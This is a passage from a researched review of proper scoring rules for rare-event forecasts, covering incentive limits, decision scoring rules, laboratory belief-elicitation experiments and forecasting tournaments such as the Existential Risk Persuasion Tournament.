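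The choice of rule barely changes the index, but it matters a great deal for rare events. As t approaches zero, the best rule's weight grows like 1/t^1.4, faster than the log score's (1/t) but slower than the boosting rule's (1/t^1.5). With the rescaled payments and c again set to a millionth, the stopping formula gives the following numbers.

| Rule | Flips at p = 0.5 | Flips at p = 0.001 | Heads expected at p = 0.001 |
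|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1,730 | 110 | 0.1 |
| Log | 1,610 | 1,610 | 1.6 |
| Best for average error | 1,230 | 6,400 | 6.4 |

The column for 0.001 is again an extrapolation, but the direction is clear. The best rule encourages fewer flips of fair coins and many more of very biased ones. This is possible because the coins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so extra weight near zero adds very little to the average payment.

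This rule is not necessarily the best one for a client who worries about disasters. Neyman and colleagues minimize absolute error, and rare events barely affect their index. Coins with a probability below 1% contribute less than half a percent of it under the quadratic or log score. By the same method, a client who minds large errors more than small ones should put less weight near zero. For squared error, the best weight grows like 1/t. As the client raises the error to higher powers, the best weight near zero eventually falls to nothing, and the expert has almost no reason to distinguish 98% from 99%, or 2% from 1%.

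### A limit on what research can earn

A client can strengthen any of these incentives by paying more per point, but a cap on payments limits how much. If the adviser's report can change their payment by at most B when the disaster happens, then perfect information about the disaster can raise their expected pay by at most B times the probability they gave the disaster beforehand.

The proof compares an adviser who knows for certain whether the disaster will happen with one who does no research and reports zero. If there is no disaster, both report zero and receive the same payment. If there is one, the informed adviser receives at most B more. An adviser whose prior probability of disaster is p therefore expects to gain at most p × B from knowing the outcome. An uninformed adviser may do better by reporting something other than zero, which would make the information worth even less.

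If payments can vary by $1 million and an adviser's prior probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the adviser can expect to gain at most $1,000 by investigating. This limit applies to every payment formula, whatever its weight function, and it assumes perfect information, which real research never provides. The limit depends on the adviser's own prior, so advisers who think catastrophe least likely have the least financial incentive to investigate. One who starts out thinking the risk is 1 in a million can expect to gain at most $1.

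The capped rule Li and colleagues sought comes closest to this limit. When the forecaster either does the research or doesn't, the best rule is a bet at odds set by the prior probability. For a prior of 1 in 1,000 and payments between zero and $1 million, the client can offer the adviser a choice of two tickets. One pays $1 million only if the disaster happens, and the other pays $1,001 only if it doesn't. An adviser who believes the probability is 1 in 1,000 expects $1,000 from either ticket, and research is valuable because it helps them choose the better one.

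Suppose a study will move the adviser's probability from 1 in 1,000 to either 1 in 10,000 or 19 in 10,000, with equal chances. The table shows how much the study would add to the adviser's expected pay under three scoring rules with the same $1 million range of payments. The log score has no lower limit, so here the client accepts only reports between 1 in a million and 999,999 in a million.

| Rule | Value of the study to the adviser | Value of knowing the outcome |
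|---|---|---|
| Bet at 1 in 1,000 | $450 | $1,000 |
| Log, with limited reports | $36 | $572 |
| Quadratic | $0.81 | $999 |

The quadratic score pays nearly the maximum for perfect information but almost nothing for the partial information that a study of a rare risk usually provides.

The same study is worth about $1 million to the company with the $3 million safeguard. If the risk turns out to be 1 in 10,000, as it does half the time, the company can skip the safeguard and accept an expected loss of $1 million, saving $2 million. But the adviser gets only $450 of the study's value, even under the best rule. If the study costs the adviser $5,000, the client needs a range of $11 million under the bet, $140 million under the log score and $6.2 billion under the quadratic score before the adviser will do it.

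The company might do better to pay for the study directly, if it can check that the adviser did it properly. It could also pay a flat fee and hope for careful work, though these models assume that only expected pay motivates effort.

### Where to place the bet

Like the rule with its weight concentrated around 1 in 1,000, the bet only rewards the adviser for learning which side of that number the risk is on. Li and colleagues point out that a client can make the rule strictly proper by adding a small amount of a strictly proper one, which barely weakens the incentive. But then only that small addition rewards the adviser for saying how large the risk is.

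The client also has to know the adviser's prior. If it mistakenly sets the bet at 3 in 1,000, neither possible result of the study would move the adviser's probability across that threshold, so the study would not raise the adviser's expected payment. Li and colleagues show that a client can estimate the prior from samples with a negligible loss of incentive. But they measure this loss relative to the whole range of payments, and for a rare event the entire incentive is a tiny part of that range.

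For a client who knows nothing about the prior, the quadratic score's guarantee is within a factor of 32 of the best any single rule can offer. If the best bet would be worth a fraction c of the range, the quadratic score is always worth at least c², and no single rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32c².

The best rule also depends on how the model describes research. According to Li and colleagues, the forecaster in Osband's model works to reduce the variance of an estimate, and Osband's constraints make the quadratic score the best one. The bet does better when the forecaster makes a single yes-or-no choice about research, and the rule that Neyman and colleagues found does better when the forecaster buys research in a long series of small purchases. A company that doesn't know how its adviser works therefore can't simply copy any of these rules.

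A more promising idea applies to clients with many questions. Li and colleagues developed it with peer grading in mind, where students mark several aspects of each other's work. They show that scoring every aspect separately and adding up the scores can waste most of the incentive. Scoring the forecaster on only one aspect, which the forecaster chooses, is often much better.

Suppose the company asks about 1,000 independent factories, each with a disaster risk of 1 in 1,000, and can vary its total payment by $1 million. If it spreads the money evenly, each factory gets a range of $1,000, and perfect information about all the factories is worth only $1,000. If it lets the adviser place one $1 million bet on a factory of their choice, perfect information is worth about $632,000, because there is a 63% chance that at least one factory will have a disaster. The payment limit still holds, because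 the relevant probability is now that of a disaster at one or more of the factories.

The improvement is this large only if research can identify a factory in serious danger. If the adviser can learn at most that a factory's risk is 19 in 10,000, one large bet is worth about $900, compared with $450 for 1,000 small ones.

### When the adviser also recommends what to do

In all these models, the client's decision doesn't affect the event that determines the score. But the company wants the probability to decide whether to buy the safeguard, which prevents the disaster.

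Suppose the adviser believes the risk is 1 in 10,000 and the company pays by the Brier score. If the adviser reports that risk, the company doesn't buy the safeguard, and the adviser's expected score is −0.0001. If the adviser instead reports 4 in 10,000, which is above the company's threshold of 3 in 10,000, the company buys the safeguard, which prevents any disaster, and the adviser is certain to score −0.00000016. The Brier score therefore gives the adviser a reason to exaggerate, and the company spends $3 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 million.

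Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study this problem in general. An expert recommends one of several actions and predicts what will happen if the client takes it. The client follows the recommendation, sees the outcome and pays the expert based on the prediction and the outcome. Nobody sees what the other actions would have led to. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payment rules make it best for the expert to recommend the right action and predict honestly, whatever the expert believes.

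Ordinary scoring rules fail because they favour predictable actions. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to end badly. The expert can predict the bad outcome perfectly, so they get the best Brier score by recommending the bad action.

Their main result is that, apart from the recommendation itself, the client can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal only one fact about the recommended action, its expected utility (the average value to the client of its possible outcomes). The client can't also give a strict incentive to reveal the probability of a disaster.

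Suppose plans A and B give the client the same expected utility, but an honest expert would expect to earn more by recommending B. If A then became very slightly better, the client would want A, but the expert would still recommend B. To prevent this, the client has to make an honest expert's expected pay the same for all plans with the same expected utility.

The other half of the argument uses the earlier graph of straight lines under a curve. The honest expert's pay is the same for all plans with the same expected utility, so the curve is flat across those plans. If the line for some report touches the curve in the middle of a flat stretch, the line must follow the whole stretch, because it can't rise above the curve. A false prediction with the right expected utility therefore earns exactly as much as an honest one.

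Suppose a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs $10 billion, a 75% chance of a $40 million profit, and otherwise breaks even. Its expected value is $20 million. An adviser could claim that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of the profit is 52.5%. The expected value is still $20 million, so under any rule of the kind Oesterheld and Conitzer consider, the adviser loses nothing by understating the probability of disaster tenfold.

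### Paying the adviser in shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that all the rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. If the price per share rises as the expert buys more, the expert stops when the price reaches what they think a share is worth, which reveals their estimate of the project's value. Once the expert owns some shares, they also want the client to choose the best plan.

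With shares, an adviser loses money by understating the chance of disaster and changing nothing else. In the example, this would raise the plan's apparent value from $20 million to $29 million. Suppose the share price starts at zero and rises steadily, so that an adviser who claims $29 million must buy 0.01% of the project and would lose $1 million in a disaster. An honest adviser would buy about 0.007%. The dishonest adviser overpays for the extra shares and loses about $140 on them on average. This loss is small, but much larger than the $0.81 that the same understatement costs under a Brier score with a $1 million range. However, the adviser can avoid it entirely by also lowering the reported chance of a profit to 52.5%, which brings the apparent value back to $20 million.

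When there are several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer add the condition that any expert who might know something that would change the decision must not profit if the project fails. The ticket that pays $1 million in a disaster breaks this condition, and an adviser holding it would want to recommend the most dangerous plan. The client can fix this by subtracting $1 million from the adviser's payment whenever a disaster happens, whichever ticket the adviser chose. This doesn't change which ticket the adviser prefers, but the adviser no longer gains from a disaster.

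### Ways round the result

The result depends on there being at least three possible outcomes, on the payment rule working for every belief the expert might have, and on the client always following the recommendation. With only two outcomes, the expected utility already determines the probability, so a company that cares only about whether a disaster happens can work out the adviser's probability from the reported expected value.

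A client that is willing to choose at random can elicit much more from the expert. In a scheme by Chen, Kash and colleagues that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, the expert predicts the outcomes of every action. The client usually takes the action that looks best but gives each of the others some chance, then divides the expert's score by the probability of the action it took. If that probability was 1 in 1,000, the score is multiplied by 1,000, so the expert has the same incentive to predict the outcomes of every action honestly.

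This solution is unattractive for disasters. It works only if the company sometimes goes ahead with a plan that its adviser considers too dangerous. If the company does so 1 time in 1,000, a $1 million range of payments becomes a $1 billion range. And if that plan has a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, the company will choose it and then see the disaster only once in a million decisions.

The client could instead separate the two jobs. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one expert sometimes knows the best action, and the client always follows that expert's recommendation when there is one. The client can then pay a second expert by the Brier score for predicting the outcome, since the second expert has no influence on the decision. A company could similarly pay a second expert by the log score for estimating the probability of a disaster. But this works only if the second expert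 has no influence, and a company that hears of a serious risk will usually want to act on it. The original problem returns if the expert knows that a high enough number will stop the plan.

The client can also score predictions of evidence it will see before deciding, such as the result of a safety test. The recommendation can't change that result, so Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem allows a strict incentive to predict it honestly. Scoring these predictions has the same strengths and limits as scoring near misses.

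## Laboratory experiments: how people respond to weak score incentives

The models in the previous section assume that people respond to expected pay, even when one report pays only slightly more than another. Laboratory experiments can test that assumption, but an experimenter can't tell whether a report is honest without knowing what the person believes. Several experiments therefore show people a probability and pay them to repeat it, and a surprising number of people report something else.

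### Paying with a chance of a prize

Liu and Saona's risk-averse analyst may prefer a certain 75 to an uncertain average of 81.25, so a Brier score paid in money can pull her report towards 50%. The binarized scoring rule, described by Hossain and Okui (2009) in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, is designed to prevent this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The forecaster reports q, and the experimenter calculates the squared error, (q − x)², once the outcome x is known. A computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster wins the prize if the number is above the squared error. The chance of winning is therefore 1 − (q − x)².

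Under this rule, the analyst has an 81.25% chance of the prize if she honestly reports 75%, and a 75% chance if she reports 50%. She either wins the prize or doesn't, so she can't accept a lower average in return for a safer middle amount. Anyone who prefers winning should choose the report with the higher chance.

But the rule doesn't make the incentive stronger. If the prize is $8, an adviser who believes the probability is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 10,000 gives up less than a thousandth of a cent on average.

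Hossain and Okui compared the binarized and quadratic rules with 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw the contents of an urn of 100 balls in three colours, then reported the chance that a random draw would (or would not) produce a particular colour. After ten practice rounds, they answered one question for money under each rule. The average squared error was 106 under the binarized rule and 170 under the quadratic rule, a difference that was only just statistically significant. These averages correspond to typical errors of 10.3 and 13.0 percentage points. (Hossain and Okui say that reports were 8 points closer to the truth under the binarized rule, but 8 is the square root of the difference between the average squared errors, which isn't the same thing.)

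Reports under the quadratic rule leaned towards 50%, especially among students who had seemed more risk-averse in an earlier task. Risk aversion made no detectable difference under the binarized rule. Hossain and Okui's linear fits imply that students facing a 5% chance would report about 12.5% under the quadratic rule and 7% under the binarized one.

### What people do when they can see the payoffs

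*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) proposes a practical test for scoring rules, which is whether people who know the incentives report more honestly than people who don't. With the binarized scoring rule, people who knew the incentives did not report more honestly.

Their participants, students at the University of Pittsburgh, saw a red urn and a blue urn, along with the chance that the computer would select the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The first question in each of ten rounds asked how likely the red urn was. All the participants learned that their most accurate guess gave them the best chance of winning the $8 prize. Groups of about 60 people differed only in what else they knew about the payoffs. The table shows how often they reported a number other than the one they had just seen.

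| Information about the payoffs | All false reports | When the chance was 50% | When it was not 50% | Not 50%, and report moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chance of winning for each report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description of the method without these numbers | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
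| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

In the group given exact payoffs, false reports were off by an average of 17 percentage points, and 85% of participants made at least one. Another group started without the payoff numbers but was shown, after each round, the chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

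Danz and colleagues think some participants were hedging. Suppose the red urn has an 80% chance. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%, a loss worth 8 cents. One participant explained that an answer of 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize either way.

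Others had trouble combining the two chances. The calculator did this for them and cut false reports by about a quarter when the true chance wasn't 50%. Risk aversion, which Danz and colleagues measured separately, didn't predict who misreported.

In a separate test, 162 people chose between the same pairs of winning chances without being asked for a probability. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. Showing participants the payoffs also increased false reports under the quadratic rule, from 25.6% to 39.2% in online groups of 60.

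Hedging looks even more tempting when an event is rare. Suppose an adviser believes the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 but reports 10%. Their chance of winning the prize rises from 0.2% to 19% if the disaster happens and falls from 99.9999% to 99% if it doesn't. The overall reduction in their chance of winning is again about one percentage point, this time for a report 100 times too high. In the Pittsburgh experiment, the average pull towards 50% was about twice as strong at 20% and 80% as at 30% and 70%. If that trend continued to very small probabilities, people would greatly overstate them.

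A pull towards the centre can also hide real disagreements. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which men were more confident than women of winning an arithmetic contest. When participants didn't see the payoffs, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher, on average, than women with similar scores did. The gap was only 4 points, and no longer statistically significant, when participants saw the payoffs.

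### A different screen and a different result

Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, found much more honesty. They had people at Ohio State University answer questions both alone and in pairs. Partners discussed each answer in a chat window, so the researchers could read what they believed and whether they planned to report something else.

One group used the binarized rule and another used a price list. Each row of the list offers a choice between $8 if the event happens and a stated chance of $8, and that chance rises from 1% to 100% down the list. The row at which someone switches to the stated chance reveals their probability. The computer picks one row at random and pays according to the person's choice in that row. A third group was told only that honesty was best.

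A fourth group had a proportional rule, under which their chance of winning equaled the probability they gave to what happened. This rule rewards rounding to 0% or 100% instead of reporting honestly. Healy and Kagel didn't tell this group which report was best.

In one easy question, 12 of the 20 balls in a jar were red, so the right answer was 60%. The table shows how many people gave that answer.

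| Payment method | Correct alone | Correct in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Price list | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Binarized rule | 96.6% | 100% |
| No payoff information | 92.1% | 96.4% |
| Proportional rule | 89.8% | 100% |

Under the proportional rule, a report of 100% would have raised the chance of winning from 52% to 60%, worth 64 cents. Almost nobody took advantage of this. Healy and Kagel suggest that people aren't very sensitive to incentives and dislike lying.

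The chats generally support them. Of the 61 pairs using the binarized rule, 16 experimented with the payoff calculator and 8 reported something other than a belief they had stated. Of the 61 pairs using the price list, 3 experimented with the calculator and 3 reported something other than a stated belief. People often turned to the calculator when they had no idea of the answer. One pair discussing the capital of Australia chose 100% over 95% because it seemed to give a better chance of winning.

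These results don't directly contradict the Pittsburgh ones. The easy probability questions in Ohio had answers of 50% and 60%, while most of the hedging in Pittsburgh was at 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%. At 50%, where the two experiments overlap, 15% of individuals in Ohio and 25% in Pittsburgh gave a wrong answer under the binarized rule when the payoffs were displayed.

Healy and Kagel ran a version of the Pittsburgh experiment online, with about 100 American adults in each of five groups. They concluded that the results depend on the interface. Their participants typed a number, while those in Pittsburgh used a slider that may have made exact answers harder to give. Healy and Kagel also suspect that the Pittsburgh screen displayed the true probability at too small a size and drew attention to the changing payoffs. But they also changed the instructions, the calculator, the illustrations and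 the size of the payments, so their replication can't show which change mattered. They ask people not to describe it as a failure to replicate.

The two teams' findings support similar practical advice. Healy and Kagel would explain the payment method in the instructions, leave the details off the decision screen and tell people that they earn the most by reporting honestly. In Pittsburgh, the group that received a description without numbers was nearly as accurate as the group that received no description. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about relying on withheld details, because incentives are supposed to make people more honest, and here they seem to work best when people can't see them clearly.

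### Working hard for a flat fee

An earlier pair of experiments at the University of Amsterdam tested whether a score makes people work harder. In *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) showed subjects 20 wheels of fortune, each partly blue and partly yellow. Subjects didn't know the proportions but could watch up to 20 spins of each wheel before estimating the chance of blue. Each spin took just over three seconds. The quadratic rule determined the pay of 23 subjects, while 33 others earned the same amount whatever they said.

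The two groups watched similar numbers of spins and made equally good estimates. In three rounds with fairly extreme wheels, the flat-fee group's estimates would have earned more under the quadratic rule than the estimates of the subjects who were paid under that rule. But this may be due to chance, since there was no significant difference over all 20 rounds.

The task is almost the same as Neyman and colleagues' model of buying coin flips, and their formula shows how weak the financial incentive was. For someone who has watched ten spins and thinks blue and yellow equally likely, an eleventh adds about 0.08 US cents to expected pay, or roughly a dollar an hour. Sonnemans and Offerman called the number of spins "remarkably high" in both groups, so something besides money was motivating people.

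They still recommend paying for accuracy. Their subjects may have enjoyed the task, and had already committed to spending an hour or so in the laboratory. If a second, better-paid task had competed for their attention, they might have neglected the wheels. In three other studies, cited by Danz and colleagues, people who were paid for accuracy gave better reports than people who weren't.

The flat-fee group had no financial reason to be accurate, and the people under the proportional rule had a reason to lie, yet most of them did what the experimenter asked. A weak incentive may therefore do little harm when the forecaster is willing to be honest and has no other reason to misreport. The company's adviser may have such a reason, because a gloomy forecast could put a contract at risk or a cautious one could protect them from blame.

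### How attitudes to risk change a report

Risk aversion can move a report far from an adviser's true belief because the expected payment falls very little as the report moves away from that belief. Suppose a client pays $1,000 × [1 − (q − x)²] and an adviser believes the probability is 1 in 1,000. Reporting 1 in 100 lowers the adviser's average payment by 8 cents but narrows the gap between the two possible payments by $18. Even mild risk aversion is therefore enough to make a small misreport worthwhile.

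For a risk-averse adviser who maximizes expected utility, the best report satisfies

reported odds = believed odds × (value of an extra dollar if the event happens ÷ value of an extra dollar if it does not)

An extra dollar is usually worth more to someone who has just received the lower payment. Suppose the adviser has $1,000 of their own and values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to their wealth. They would have about $1,000 after a disaster and $2,000 otherwise, and so would report about 2 in 1,000, twice their real belief. An adviser with $100,000 would report about 1.01 in 1,000, only 1% above their real belief. By this reasoning, payments of a few dollars should hardly distort anyone's report. People who hedge in the laboratory seem to consider the prize separately from their other money.

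Probability weighting, the tendency to give small probabilities too much weight in decisions and large ones too little, can have a similar effect. Kahneman and Tversky first described it. Someone who believes an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance but weights it as 1 in 100 will prefer the payments that go with a report of 1 in 100.

A client who knows how an adviser values money can adjust the payments to cancel out the adviser's risk aversion. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (2015) traces this idea to Winkler's work in 1969. But as the title indicates, these rules reveal the weight the adviser gives to a probability, so the client still has to work out the probability from that weight.

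The binarized rule avoids the problem only under certain conditions. Hossain and Okui prove that honest reporting can still be best under probability weighting if people weight their overall chance of winning and losing doesn't feel like a gain. Healy and Kagel point out that honesty may no longer be best if people weight the chance of the event and the chance of the prize separately. The price list doesn't require people to combine these two chances.

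Researchers can also let people misreport and correct the answers afterwards. In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) first ask people to report on events with known probabilities. If someone reports 30% whenever the real chance is 20%, the researcher can interpret a later report of 30% as a belief of 20%. Hossain and Okui object that this takes time and assumes that people distort their answers in the same way in both parts of the experiment.

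It is unclear how much people's reports need to be corrected. In the first of the 2001 experiments, Sonnemans and Offerman used choices between gambles to correct the reports of 18 subjects. The correction moved the average report only from 60.8% to 60.3%, and 79% of the individual reports changed by 5 percentage points or less. The distortion was easier to see in the 2009 experiment, where Offerman and colleagues had 93 subjects report known probabilities. The subjects reported 50% about three times as often as they should have.

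A method that makes only small corrections to ordinary probabilities may still correct tiny ones badly. The gambles in the 2001 experiment had chances between 10% and 90%, and Sonnemans and Offerman filled in the range below 10% with a straight line to zero. One subject behaved as though 10% were zero, so the method would have corrected any report of 0% from that subject to 5%. That is 50 times too high for someone who believed the chance was 1 in 1,000.

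A client could add calibration questions with known chances of around 1 in 1,000 and use the answers to correct the adviser's other reports. But the adviser would have almost no financial reason to answer those questions carefully either, so the correction might mostly reflect careless answers.

### From ordinary chances to 1 in 1,000

In the questions where participants knew the probability, none of these experiments tested a chance as small as 1 in 1,000. The lowest known chance above zero was 20% in Pittsburgh, 5% in the 2009 Amsterdam experiment, and at least 1% in Hokkaido, where the urn held only 100 balls. The Pittsburgh participants also updated their estimates after seeing balls from the selected urn, but because of how the urns were set up, the right answer was then either zero or at least about 1%. When the balls proved which urn it was, 84.5% of reports were exactly 0% or 100%,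 so people don't always hedge when the answer is certain.

The answer formats would have been a problem too, because the Pittsburgh slider and the forms used in Hokkaido and in the 2001 Amsterdam experiments accepted only whole percentages. Someone who thought the probability was 1 in 1,000 would have had to report either 0%, which rules the event out, or 1%, which is ten times too high.

Even with a finer scale, participants would have almost no incentive to report small probabilities accurately, and they would rarely learn from experience that a report was bad. If 60 people each answered ten independent questions about a 1-in-1,000 event, the chance that the event never happened in any of the 600 questions would be 55%. Whenever it didn't happen, any report of 1% or less would earn at least a 99.99% chance of the prize.

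Laboratory questions with known answers also leave out most of the work of forecasting a catastrophe. When Healy and Kagel asked pairs to update a probability after two pieces of evidence, more than 90% answered wrongly under the price list and the binarized rule, as did all the pairs given no payoff information. The pairs' chats suggest that they were confused, and a stronger incentive to report honestly wouldn't correct a miscalculation.

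These experiments also don't show how people would behave if a false report were worth a lot to them. Under the proportional rule, only 3 of 30 pairs experimented with the payoffs, so many of the others may not have noticed that they could earn more by lying. An adviser who risked losing a $50,000 contract would probably notice the incentive to lie.

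## Forecasting tournaments: what scores reveal about low-probability forecasts

In forecasting tournaments, people predict wars, elections and epidemics, whereas laboratory subjects mostly predict draws from urns and spins of wheels. The organisers score the forecasts as the outcomes become known. Some participants have given estimates as low as 1 in a million. The results show how much the choice of scoring rule matters with real forecasters, and how far a good record on everyday questions justifies trusting someone's forecast of a catastrophe.

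### Ten forecasters and 21 questions

Researchers used to think that the choice among standard scoring rules made little practical difference. Merkle and Steyvers quote a 1970 study in which different rules led to "essentially the same rankings". Merkle and Steyvers checked this with data from ACES (the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System), a website where members of the public forecast world events. It had over 1,000 forecasters and over 200 questions, but forecasters chose which questions to answer, so few had answered the same ones. They found ten who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions.

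| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier rank | Log score | Log rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.09 | 1 | −0.61 | 3 |
| 9 | −0.15 | 2 | −0.78 | 5 |
| 1 | −0.16 | 3 | −1.08 | 10 |
| 5 | −0.17 | 4 | −0.49 | 1 |
| 6 | −0.20 | 5 | −1.00 | 9 |
| 7 | −0.20 | 6 | −0.58 | 2 |
| 8 | −0.21 | 7 | −0.99 | 8 |
| 2 | −0.23 | 8 | −0.70 | 4 |
| 4 | −0.31 | 9 | −0.94 | 7 |
| 10 | −0.31 | 10 | −0.87 | 6 |

The correlation between the Brier score and log score rankings is only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Forecaster 1, who tended to give extreme forecasts, came third under the Brier score and last under the log score. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have come ninth out of eleven under the Brier score and fourth under the log score.

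A single confident mistake can cause this kind of disagreement. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% instead of 5% to one event that then happens. Over 21 questions, this lowers their average Brier score by 0.0045, about 2% of the gap between the best and worst of the ten. It lowers their average log score by 0.19, almost a third of the corresponding gap.

This small sample shows that two strictly proper rules can rank the same forecasters very differently, but not how often this happens. If the ten forecasters were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. Leaving out Forecaster 1 raises the sample correlation from 0.15 to 0.38. Merkle and Steyvers caution that rankings might change less with more forecasters. The data also can't show which rule picked the better forecasters. That would require comparing how each rule's top forecasters did on new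 questions.

Merkle and Steyvers also compared the average forecast with each of 624 people who had answered at least eight questions, using only the questions that person had chosen. Under the Brier score, the average forecast beat 519 of them, or 83%. Under a rule from the beta family with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333, or 53%. A "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, such as a new conflict or a new leader. Merkle and Steyvers infer that the average forecast did well when nothing changed and badly when something did. The beta-family rule severely penalizes a low forecast when the event happens.

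The 95% confidence intervals for these two percentages, 80–86% and 49–57%, are probably too narrow because they treat the 624 comparisons as independent. Many of these people answered the same questions, so one surprising event could have changed hundreds of comparisons. The rule also isn't designed for very small risks. Its weight centres on about 10%, and near zero that weight grows more slowly than the log score's. The average forecast beat just over 80% of people under both the Brier and log scores.

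Letting people choose their questions can also discourage good forecasters from forecasting small risks. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* gives an example in which the crowd puts an event at 5% and one forecaster knows it won't happen. That forecaster can report zero, but this beats the crowd's Brier score by just 0.0025. (The paper's figure is 0.00125 because its formula divides by two.) Good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by at least 0.05 per question, so even a perfect answer here would lower their average. Ranking people by their total instead of their average removes this particular problem.

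### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked directly about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants forecast alone, discussed their forecasts with others of the same type, then saw what other groups had said. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and typically spent dozens of hours taking part.

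The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI. A summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute gives these medians:

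| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 is 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. If AI hasn't caused extinction by then, the superforecasters' forecast will score better by only 0.0009 under the Brier score and 0.027 under the log score. Someone who today considers the two forecasts equally likely to be right should be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' forecast after seeing no extinction by 2100. If AI does cause extinction, the experts' forecast will score better by 2.07 log points, but almost no one will be alive to check.

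Scores on the 2030 question will be even less informative. If AI hasn't caused extinction by then, the superforecasters' median will score better by 0.0002 under the log score and 0.00000004 under the Brier score.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward participants. They gave prizes for persuasive explanations and, for questions about years after 2030, rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

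### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, an organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two separate teams (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021, *Reciprocal Scoring*). Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and earns more the smaller the squared distance between the prediction and the actual median. The organiser can score everyone as soon as the forecasts are in.

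Forecasters rewarded for matching each other's answers could agree on one without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, or all repeat a figure from a quick search. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the group always researches the question thoroughly, and everyone expects thorough research to lead to the same answer, they can be sure of winning only by doing the research too.

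Reciprocal scoring reveals errors in small probabilities sooner, but the penalty for them can still be tiny. If the other team's median is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 loses 0.00000081, exactly the expected loss from the same error under the Brier score. But the organiser knows the other team's median, so can see the error without waiting for thousands of questions to resolve. The organiser could also increase the penalty by measuring distance between the logarithms of the two probabilities. A tenfold error would then carry the same penalty at 1 in a million as at 1 in 1,000, and the forecaster wouldn't face a ruinous penalty if a disaster happened.

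To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes based on their Brier scores. Another competed for the same prizes by predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win $100 only in a random draw. The table shows each group's median accuracy, measured in standard deviations above the control group's mean.

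| Group | Accuracy of central estimate | Accuracy of full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Brier score | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Both kinds of prize improved accuracy. The two groups' central estimates were about equally good, but the Brier group did significantly better across the full range of each person's forecast, from the 5th to the 95th percentile (p = 0.03). The abstract's claim that the two groups were equally accurate is therefore a little too strong.

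*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the experiment didn't test the full method, because participants predicted a separate panel instead of each other. This probably made the task easier to trust. The superforecasters on that panel were competing on real outcomes due within a month, so predicting their forecasts was close to predicting the truth. The XPT's forecasts for 2100 had no such outcomes to be scored against. The experiment also didn't ask about any event as unlikely as 1 in 1,000.

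Karger and colleagues then used reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can resolve. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies, most of which the country would never adopt. The teams largely agreed, which shows that the method can produce a consensus but is much weaker evidence that the consensus was right.

### Shared errors

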